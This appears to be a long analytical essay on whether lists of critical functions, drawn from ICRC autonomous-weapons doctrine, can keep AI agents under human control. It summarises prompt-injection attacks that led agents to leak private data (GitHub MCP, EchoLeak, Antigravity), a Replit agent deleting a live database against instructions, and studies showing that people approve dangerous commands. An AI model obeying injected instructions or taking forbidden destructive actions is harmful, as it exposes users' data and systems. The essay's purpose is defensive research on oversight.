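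Some effects are also hard to detect. A bank can tell when money leaves an account, but detecting a disclosure requires knowing what a text means and who will read it. If the calendar agent writes "moved because of clinic visit" in the description of a shared meeting, it has disclosed the appointment through `update_event` without sending any email. An effect-based rule covers this in principle, but only a check of the sentence's meaning would catch it.

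### What caution costs

Treating anything unclassified as critical makes up for gaps in the list. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, the tool would run by default without anyone's approval. That would fall to 5.4 percent if every application asked the user unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. The tools in the remaining pairs are wrongly labelled as one or the other.

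But the applications would also ask about far more harmless tools, 82.6 percent of the pairs instead of 32.5 percent. The researchers' program had flagged these tools as suspicious, so the figure for all tools may differ. Even so, users would often have to approve tools that could do no damage.

Auto mode shows the same trade-off. Its quick first check alone would miss 6.6 percent of dangerous actions in real use, compared with 17 percent for the full system, but it would block 8.5 percent of harmless actions, compared with 0.4 percent. For an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day, that is 85 interruptions instead of four.

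A vendor can avoid many of these prompts by limiting what the unclassified tool can reach. If `run_code` has no network connection or passwords and can't touch the user's files, it can do little more than calculate, and the agent has to use `send_email` for every message. The list of critical functions is then complete for that agent, because it can affect the outside world only through tools the vendor built. But the agent can no longer look up a train timetable, and Anthropic calls such sandboxes high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. The restriction seems worthwhile for a calendar agent but not for a general assistant, which people buy because they don't know in advance what they will ask of it.

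### A test of coverage

Researchers could settle empirically whether a list of effects is good enough. They would fix the list first, then collect harmful actions by agents whose tools were released afterwards. Independent assessors would decide whether each action fell under an entry, based on what happened rather than on the tools' labels. The researchers would also need harmless actions, preferably safe twins like those of Wu's team, because otherwise a list that covered every action would get a perfect score.

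Three kinds of failure should be counted separately. The list may omit the harm, software may fail to detect an effect that is on the list, or it may detect the effect and wrongly conclude that the user wanted it. Only the first is evidence against listing functions in advance, and Anthropic's account of its misses suggests that the third is common.

Such a test would need about 300 harmful actions, nearly six times as many as in Anthropic's set from real use. If the list covered all of them, researchers could be 95 percent confident that it omits fewer than 1 percent of harmful actions. They would also have to repeat the test as new kinds of tools appeared. If omissions stayed rare, a regulator could rely on the list and revise it every few years. If each new kind of tool brought harms that no entry covered, safety would depend mainly on the default rule, which would interrupt users.

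## Does the risk lie in single functions or in how they combine?

Even if a regulator had a complete list of critical effects and software that always detected them, an agent could still do harm that the list doesn't cover. It might determine a decision before anyone performs a critical function, by controlling what the decision-maker sees. It might also cause harm by combining steps that are each harmless alone.

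### Why the ICRC leaves out decision support

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out decision-support systems, but the ICRC still names decision support as one of three military uses of AI that pose significant risks, along with autonomous weapons and AI in cyber operations. It warns that people may rely too much on the output.

The legal reason for the exclusion is that the law has special rules for weapons, meaning things that people design or intend to use to kill, injure or cause physical damage. According to Sari, at least one layer of human decision-making separates a decision-support system's output from any use of force.

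Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also need different safeguards because their mistakes lead to harm in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare what happens when each kind of system mistakes a civilian for a combatant. The autonomous weapon attacks unless something stops it, whereas with decision support, harm follows only if a person believes the mistake and acts on it. Limits on area and duration make sense for a weapon, but they would do little for a program that labels satellite images. Its users mainly need to be able to challenge, correct or ignore its output.

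This is a good argument for having separate rules for decision support, but not for having no rules. The same system can also switch between supporting decisions and acting by itself. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage each target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the distinction may have to depend on the particular use. Similarly, an AI agent that proposes payments starts making them by itself if its user turns off the confirmation step, even though its model and tools stay the same.

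### What software settles before an attack

Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can contribute to all four, though using them to set goals is probably still largely an aspiration.

Several such systems are in use or reportedly in use:

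- Project Maven, an American programme, detects, classifies and tracks objects in video and satellite images.
- Israel's Habsora reportedly combines phone, image and location data to suggest targets. It might check, for example, that a suspicious phone number is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst.
- Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone locations to tell operators when a target they have already chosen is at a given place.

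SIPRI reports that policymakers paid particular attention to decision support in 2025 because of accounts of AI use in Gaza and Ukraine. Much of what the public knows about the Israeli systems comes from journalists. The most useful figures would be how often operators reject a recommendation and how often those rejections are correct.

According to Sari, some systems inform a human decision that remains open, while others may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

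Early mistakes are dangerous because of the order of the checks. In the last step of NATO's procedure, just before firing, forces check that the person or object in front of them is the approved target. This prevents an attack on the house next door. But if software linked a phone number to the wrong address months earlier and the reviewers missed it, the final check would only confirm that the forces had found the address on the list. A rule about machines that select and attack targets would not apply, because people did both.

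Defenders of the ICRC's short list can rightly reply that a lawyer or officer was supposed to catch the error when approving the target, but these reviewers can catch it only if they have some evidence that did not come from the same software.

### Agents that prepare a decision

Suppose an agent reads a company's invoices, compares the bank details with its supplier records, and gives the finance officer a list of 30 payments marked "checked". All the agent's tools are read-only and the officer sends the money, so the agent performs no function on any of the lists of actions that need approval. But if it marks a fraudulent invoice "checked", the company may lose as much as if the agent had paid it.

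The more of these mistakes the officer notices, the more her approval helps. If she notices half, her approval halves the losses, but if she notices only one in 20, the losses are almost as large as if the agent made the payments without her.

A regulator could add "preparing a critical decision" to the list of critical functions, but this would also cover spreadsheets and search engines. Grading software by how independently it acts works better. The military's software matrix does this, with lighter requirements for "influential" software than for software that acts alone.

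A narrower test would be whether the person who decides could find the error with the information and time they have. The invoice agent would do badly on this test if it showed only the word "checked", and much better if it showed the bank details from the invoice next to those in the records.

A function list can sometimes cover the problem if its author defines the effect carefully. For example, an AI office assistant might pick the best five of 80 job applicants for a manager. The manager can turn down any of the five, but she never considers the other 75. The agent made the decision to reject them, and a regulator could easily put "rejecting an applicant" on a list. The invoice agent is harder to cover this way because nothing happens to anyone until the officer acts.

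### Harmless tools that combine badly

A company that vets tools one at a time can approve 20 tools in 20 reviews. But those tools form 190 pairs and, if tools can repeat, 8,000 sequences of three calls and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Nobody can review all of these, so any practical safeguard has to be a general rule about which kinds of tools may work together.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent, using GitHub projects that Invariant Labs created for the purpose. The user had one public project and several private ones, and had connected the agent to them through GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can file a report about a problem in a public project, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open reports, it followed those instructions, read private data and published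 it in the public project. The data included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

Every tool worked as intended. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the demonstration did not use a bug in the server, and Invariant Labs adds that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. Reading a problem report or one's own private project is harmless, and coding agents routinely publish proposed changes.

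Combined functions can cause harm even without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gives an example in which an agent reads a user's bank statements, calendar, contacts and search history while working on an innocent request. The searches include one about whether non-compete clauses are valid. No single source reveals that the user may be looking for a job with a competitor, but the agent infers this from the combined data and mentions it in a report that goes to the user's manager.

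### How common are dangerous combinations?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous combinations among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that gives an agent new abilities. The researchers used a program to label each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. They defined ten forbidden patterns, including reading files and sending data out, which together could let an agent leak the files.

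Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden pattern by themselves. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs. The program flagged 22 percent of those pairs because the two skills together matched a pattern that neither matched alone.

About 18 percent of these matches appear to be real risks, based on a sample of 200 that a person reviewed with the help of two language models. If a pair's matches tend to be real or false together, the researchers estimate that roughly 4 percent of the pairs are risky. At that rate, an agent with 20 skills picked at random from the 651 would have about eight risky pairs. Reviewing skills one at a time would find none of these pairs, although it would already have stopped more than half of the registry.

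A risky pair of skills does not by itself make an agent misbehave. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and changed only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. Skills determine what an agent can do, but whether it does so depends on the model and the request. Because the request was explicit, the result is little evidence of whether agents combine skills harmfully by accident during ordinary work.

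In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, all since overtaken, on 483 sequences of calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. The models completed the harm in 91 percent of simulated cases, and one of them did so in 35.5 percent of trials with real MCP tools. These results count against any check that looks only for suspicious requests, but less clearly against a list of critical functions, because the harmful last call may well be a deletion or a payment, which the list would stop whatever came before it.

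### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The GitHub demonstration depended on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material that it reads. Language models can't reliably tell such instructions from their user's. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, therefore advises people never to give one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
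- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the private data and send it out. Email assistants easily end up with all three, because an inbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

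The trifecta is easy to remember, but it covers only the theft of data. An attacker might instead want an agent to delete files or pay a bill. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases by widening the third condition. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session, meaning a stretch of work during which the model keeps the same context:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
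- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval.

The calendar agent has all three if outsiders can send invitations that appear in the calendar. Its vendor could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | How | Would this also prevent the leak of the medical appointment? |
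|---|---|---|
| A | The agent sees only events that the user or trusted colleagues created | No |
| B | The agent sees when the user is busy but not why | Yes |
| C | The user approves every email and every change | Only if the user notices the detail in the draft |

The first row is a case the rule does not cover. Nobody attacked the agent that told colleagues about the medical appointment, so keeping attackers out would not have helped. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

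The second row illustrates a dispute about the rule itself. An outsider's invitation could still contain an instruction to cancel every meeting this week, even if the agent had no information about those meetings. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) supports the rule but argues that an agent with only A and C can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label for the overlaps between two properties in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

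The rule holds under this reply, but somebody has to decide which systems are sensitive. If the office calendar is one of them, hiding the reasons for appointments does not remove B. Deciding which systems are sensitive is much like deciding which functions are critical, so the rule still requires somebody to write a list.

### Would a list have flagged the harmful step?

An incident in July 2025 favours the function-based view. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Deleting data is on almost every list of actions that should need approval, and a check outside the model could have held the command for approval, whatever led the agent to issue it. The Rule of Two would not have helped much, since no attacker was involved. Replit responded by separating test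 databases from live ones, which limits where one function may operate.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a similar problem "harmful success": an agent finishes an ordinary task but does damage along the way, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may not notice the damage because the task succeeded. Here too, the damage can come from a single step that could be included in a list.

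The list works less well when the harmful step looks routine. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a malicious web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect passwords and code and send them out through a browser. People mostly use browsers for reading, so a list that sorts tools by their usual purpose might not have flagged the last step. A list of effects would count it as a disclosure, but only if the software could tell that the visit carried private data.

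| Case | Was there an attacker? | Rule of Two | List of critical effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | Yes | Flags the agent | Flags the publication, but also every routine one |
| Antigravity demonstration | Yes | Flags the agent | Flags the disclosure only if software recognises it |
| Replit deletion | No | Misses it, unless the agent also read outside material | Flags the deletion |
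| Report to the user's manager | No | Misses it, if all the sources are trustworthy | Flags the disclosure only if software recognises it |

These four cases were chosen to illustrate different problems, so they don't show how common each problem is. But in all four, the harm happened at a single step that a good list of effects would include. The list would have been enough for the Replit deletion because the command itself was the problem. In the other three cases, a check would also have needed information about what the agent had read earlier. A person asked to approve the GitHub publication would have seen an ordinary change to a public project, unless they read it closely enough to notice the salary.

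This suggests both sides are partly right. Critical functions are a good guide to where a check should be, but the check often has to cover the whole sequence.

### Functions that become critical during a task

One way to combine the two approaches is to let a function become critical partway through a task. Software outside the model could record whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read anything from a stranger. Sending an email would need approval only after the agent had done both.

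Suppose the calendar agent sends 50 emails a day, and five of them come after it has read both an outsider's invitation and private appointments. The agent would have to ask the user 50 times under a fixed list, but only five times under the conditional rule. Invariant Labs proposes a simpler rule for GitHub, which lets an agent use only one project per session. This would have prevented the leak in its demonstration, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another at a developer's request.

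Such checks need not be slow. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a set of defences including capability checks would add 4 to 9 milliseconds to a tool call, while a model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds to respond. Guaranteeing security is much harder, because nobody has a general way to prove that components which are secure separately remain secure together. The paper treats this as an open problem.

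The record also has to carry over from one session to the next. If the agent copies a stranger's text into a calendar entry on Monday, it may read that entry on Tuesday as if the user had written it. To prevent this, the entry itself would need a label identifying the text's source, and every tool that copied the text would have to copy the label too.

Labels of this kind would not help the colleague whose meetings the calendar agent always moves, because no private data leaks and nobody outside the company is involved. A monthly cap on how many times the agent may move one person's meetings would protect her, but someone would have to think of it before the agent learned that she tends to accept the changes.

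## Does a human decision at the critical function keep control?

The calendar agent repeatedly moved the same colleague's meetings, but its user approved every change. The ICRC counts a function as autonomous only if no human intervenes, and approving a change with one click is an intervention, so by this definition the agent never moved a meeting autonomously. The method therefore depends on how much control the click gives, which depends on when and how carefully the person decides.

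### When a person must judge an attack

The ICRC and Sari describe autonomous weapons similarly but disagree about when a user can meet the legal duties. The ICRC argues that only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful, so the user must judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. It therefore treats each attack as beginning at activation, and cites the 1996 rules on mines, some of which apply from the moment someone lays a mine.

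Sari replies that the duty to verify a target has four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one those judgements were about. With a Harpy, people complete only the legal part before launch, and the weapon does much of the rest. When people activate it, there is no particular radar to verify. They also cannot fully weigh the civilian harm, because they don't know what is near a target that the weapon has not yet selected.

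Sari thinks anyone who reserves legal judgement for humans must therefore either conclude that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful, which the ICRC does not believe, or accept that machines may do part of the verifying.

The ICRC can fairly reply that, in easy cases, the user can judge all the possible strikes without knowing which will happen. An example is a weapon in a stretch of empty sea that only enemy warships could trigger. But the weapon still has to recognise a warship correctly, and Sari seems right that this is part of verification.

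The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. The ICRC also says that instructions given in advance are not enough of a precaution on their own. Users must cancel an attack, where feasible, if it becomes clear that the attack would be unlawful, and the law may require them to choose a weapon that lets them do so.

Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that remain after activation:

- The weapon sends its data to a person, who makes the judgement. This slows the weapon down.
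- The weapon makes the judgement itself. Nearly everyone agrees that current AI cannot weigh civilian harm well enough.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes it much less useful.

### Approving a plan or approving each call

Users of AI agents face a similar choice. Approving a plan once is like activation. If the calendar agent proposes to move Thursday's meeting and tell everyone, the user can judge the new time but not the email, which the agent has not written yet. Approving each consequential call is more like verifying each target.

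Sari's three options also apply here. The agent can show the user its draft, a second model can check the draft (as in Claude Code's auto mode), or the agent can stop whenever a private appointment is involved.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared human control over an agent's plan with control over its steps. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. Each participant could change the agent's plan, its individual steps, both or neither. The table shows how often the agent reached the correct result.

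| What the user could change | All six tasks | Task with a faulty plan | Task with a sound plan but a bad choice of itinerary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 6% |
| The steps | 53% | 0% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 22% |

Control over the plan helped when the plan was wrong, and control over the steps helped when the agent made mistakes carrying out a good plan. Even in these cases, most people did not fix the error. The overall differences were not statistically significant. Users who could edit the plan made good plans slightly worse on average and found the work more demanding.

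GPT-3.5 is very old, and a current agent would make fewer of these mistakes. But the pattern fits the calendar agent, whose user approved a sensible plan and never saw the email containing the disclosure. Approving the plan could have prevented the disclosure only if the plan had included the email's wording.

### How often users approve, and how often they interrupt

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post gave the figure as 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

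The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people read some requests, perhaps because plans are more detailed and less frequent than other requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another felt that following the agent too closely turned a user of AI into its maintainer.

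People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In a separate Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, the technology site The Decoder reports. After 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News, the share exceeds 40 percent, but users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, up from 5. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks.

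These users seem to be replacing approval with monitoring, which is closer to the supervision that the ICRC wants for weapons, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude Code also asked about every action by default at the time, as Anthropic notes in the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so some users may just have been changing a setting they never liked. A count of interruptions doesn't measure how many harmful actions the users missed.

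### Habituation and automation bias

People can fail as reviewers for at least two reasons. Habituation means they respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. Automation bias means they defer to what a machine proposes instead of checking it, which can happen on the first prompt. Showing fewer prompts should reduce habituation but may not reduce automation bias.

In Anthropic's largest experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

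Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, although testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with. The early rate is more worrying than the drop, because it means that testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Habituation can therefore explain only a small part of the failure.

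The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better in real work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

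A smaller trial, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people review finished work. Its 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it contained an error that they missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

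Participants fixed the silent errors in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Six tasks give participants little time to habituate, so these failures look more like automation bias or a lack of skill. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

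The results also suggest that feedback might help. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may account for some of this. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

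Passing tests does not guarantee that an agent's code is correct, since every silent error in the trial had passed the tests. Yet *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat it as a guarantee.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no reliable sign in eye movements or heart rate that software could use to tell when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. People who fixed an error spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. A log with many clicks and keystrokes is therefore poor evidence that anyone reviewed the work.

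### Would fewer decisions get more attention?

The best argument for critical functions is that they save people's attention for the decisions that matter. Some engineers already work this way. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer, Kai, uses auto mode for all his coding because he doesn't want to "click approve all the time". But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed change on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and reads each review himself. In effect, he treats affecting other teams as the one critical function.

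The experiment with the 1,053 testers gives this argument limited support. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous request a day. A user who catches 5 percent of them stops one about every 20 days. If a short list kept that user as alert as the testers were at the start of a session, they would catch 17 percent, or about one every six days. That is more than three times as many, but still far too few for any serious use.

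A short list might help more than this calculation suggests. The dangerous command in the experiment looked like all the other prompts, but people might carefully read a prompt that appears twice a week and concerns only payments. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans hints at this. Still, nobody should assume it, just as Boeing should not have assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds.

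A prompt's content probably matters as much as its frequency. A user learns almost nothing from a request to run `send_email`. A prompt that shows the draft with the words "clinic appointment" highlighted makes the problem hard to miss, much as a failed check did for the programmers. But in that case software has already found the problem, and the user only has to decide whether they object to it.

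This may be the right division of labour. Software did far better than people at recognising dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. But auto mode's typical mistake in real use is to misjudge what the user has agreed to, and the user is the authority on that. Anthropic included some of the dangerous actions in its set from real use because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch dangerous actions in their own projects.

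### When approval is only nominal

A short list of critical functions also lets vendors avoid the strict rules. If those rules cover only agents that send email without human intervention, a vendor can escape them by adding an "OK" button before each message. On a scale defined by the user's role, the agent's level would also drop, because the user changes from observer to approver. If users behave like Anthropic's testers, about 86 percent of the dangerous messages would still go out.

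Asking the user to click an approval button could make things worse. A vendor that relies on the button may drop a filter that worked better, and after an accident it can blame the user who clicked.

A regulator could respond by counting approval as human intervention only if the vendor shows that it works. The vendor would plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones, as Anthropic's vendor did, and measure how many its users refuse. As few as 29 planted requests could be enough, because if users refused all of them, the vendor could be 95 percent confident that they refuse more than 90 percent of such requests. Going by the experiments so far, most vendors would fail and would have to add other safeguards or accept the stricter class.

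The test is imperfect because users who expect planted requests may be more careful than usual. A vendor could also plant only obvious requests, so a regulator would have to choose them or at least inspect them. Even so, the test seems much better than checking whether a button exists.

### Limits set in advance

The other way to keep control is to restrict the agent before it starts, with limits like the ICRC's on targets, duration and scale. Dhanorkar found that developers already set some controls in advance, as well as planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

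Here is how a limit and an approval would handle four things that could go wrong with the calendar agent:

| What goes wrong | Limit set in advance | Approval of each email or change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts emailing 500 people | A cap of 20 emails a day stops it at 20 | The user can stop it at the first email but has to notice |
| A stranger's invitation makes it write to an outsider | A list of permitted recipients blocks the email | The user has to notice the address |
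| It tells an attendee about a medical appointment | The email goes out | The user can stop it by reading the draft |
| It moves a lunch that matters to the user for personal reasons | The change goes through | The user can refuse |

Limits work well against harms that someone can describe in advance, and they don't depend on anyone's attention. Suppose an agent tries to make ten wrongful payments of $100 in a day. A daily budget of $200 would cap the loss at $200, while a user who caught 13.6 percent of the payments would lose about $860. But the budget would also block a legitimate purchase of $300 and allow a wrongful payment of $150.

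The last two rows of the table list harms that depend on the particular case. They correspond to Sari's point about weapons. A limit defines which kinds of action are acceptable, but a person or a system still has to check the actual email.

How strict the limits are also depends on who sets them. People tired of prompts are likely to set generous budgets, just as many Claude Code users wrote themselves very permissive rules. An employer or vendor may choose tighter limits, partly because it doesn't have to click through the prompts.

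Starting with limits, as the ICRC does, seems sensible for most agents. Approval is then needed only where the harm depends on details that nobody can specify beforehand, such as the wording of an email about a private appointment. The user should also be able to stop the agent at any time.

### A trial that could settle it

A randomised trial could compare the two kinds of control. Researchers would give people an agent for their own work and assign each person to one of four groups:

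1. Users approve every call that changes something.
2. Users approve only calls on a short list of critical functions.
3. Users set limits at the start and approve nothing.
4. Users set limits and also approve the critical calls.

The trial should last several weeks or longer, because Anthropic's figures suggest that people's habits change over hundreds of sessions. Once per person, at a random moment, the agent would appear to attempt a harmful action, which would never run. For half the people, a sensible limit could block the action, such as an email to a stranger. For the rest, only a person who read it could object to it, such as an email to the right colleague that contains a private detail.

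If the short list raised the share of harmful requests that users catch from 15 percent to 30 percent, the researchers would need about 120 people per group for each kind of harm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. That is 960 people in total, slightly fewer than in Anthropic's experiment. The researchers would also need to record how much harmless work each arrangement blocked, how long users spent on approvals, and how far users loosened their limits.

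Participants could also do some of the tasks without the agent. Comparing the results would show whether reviewers miss mistakes they would have avoided by doing the work themselves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, people completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent.

If users with a short list caught no more than users who had to approve everything, the argument about saving attention would be wrong, and critical functions would mainly help decide where to put software checks. If users loosened their limits so much that most of the harmful requests got through, someone else would have to set the limits. Approval would be worth the interruptions if the fourth group caught many of the private details that the third group's limits let through.
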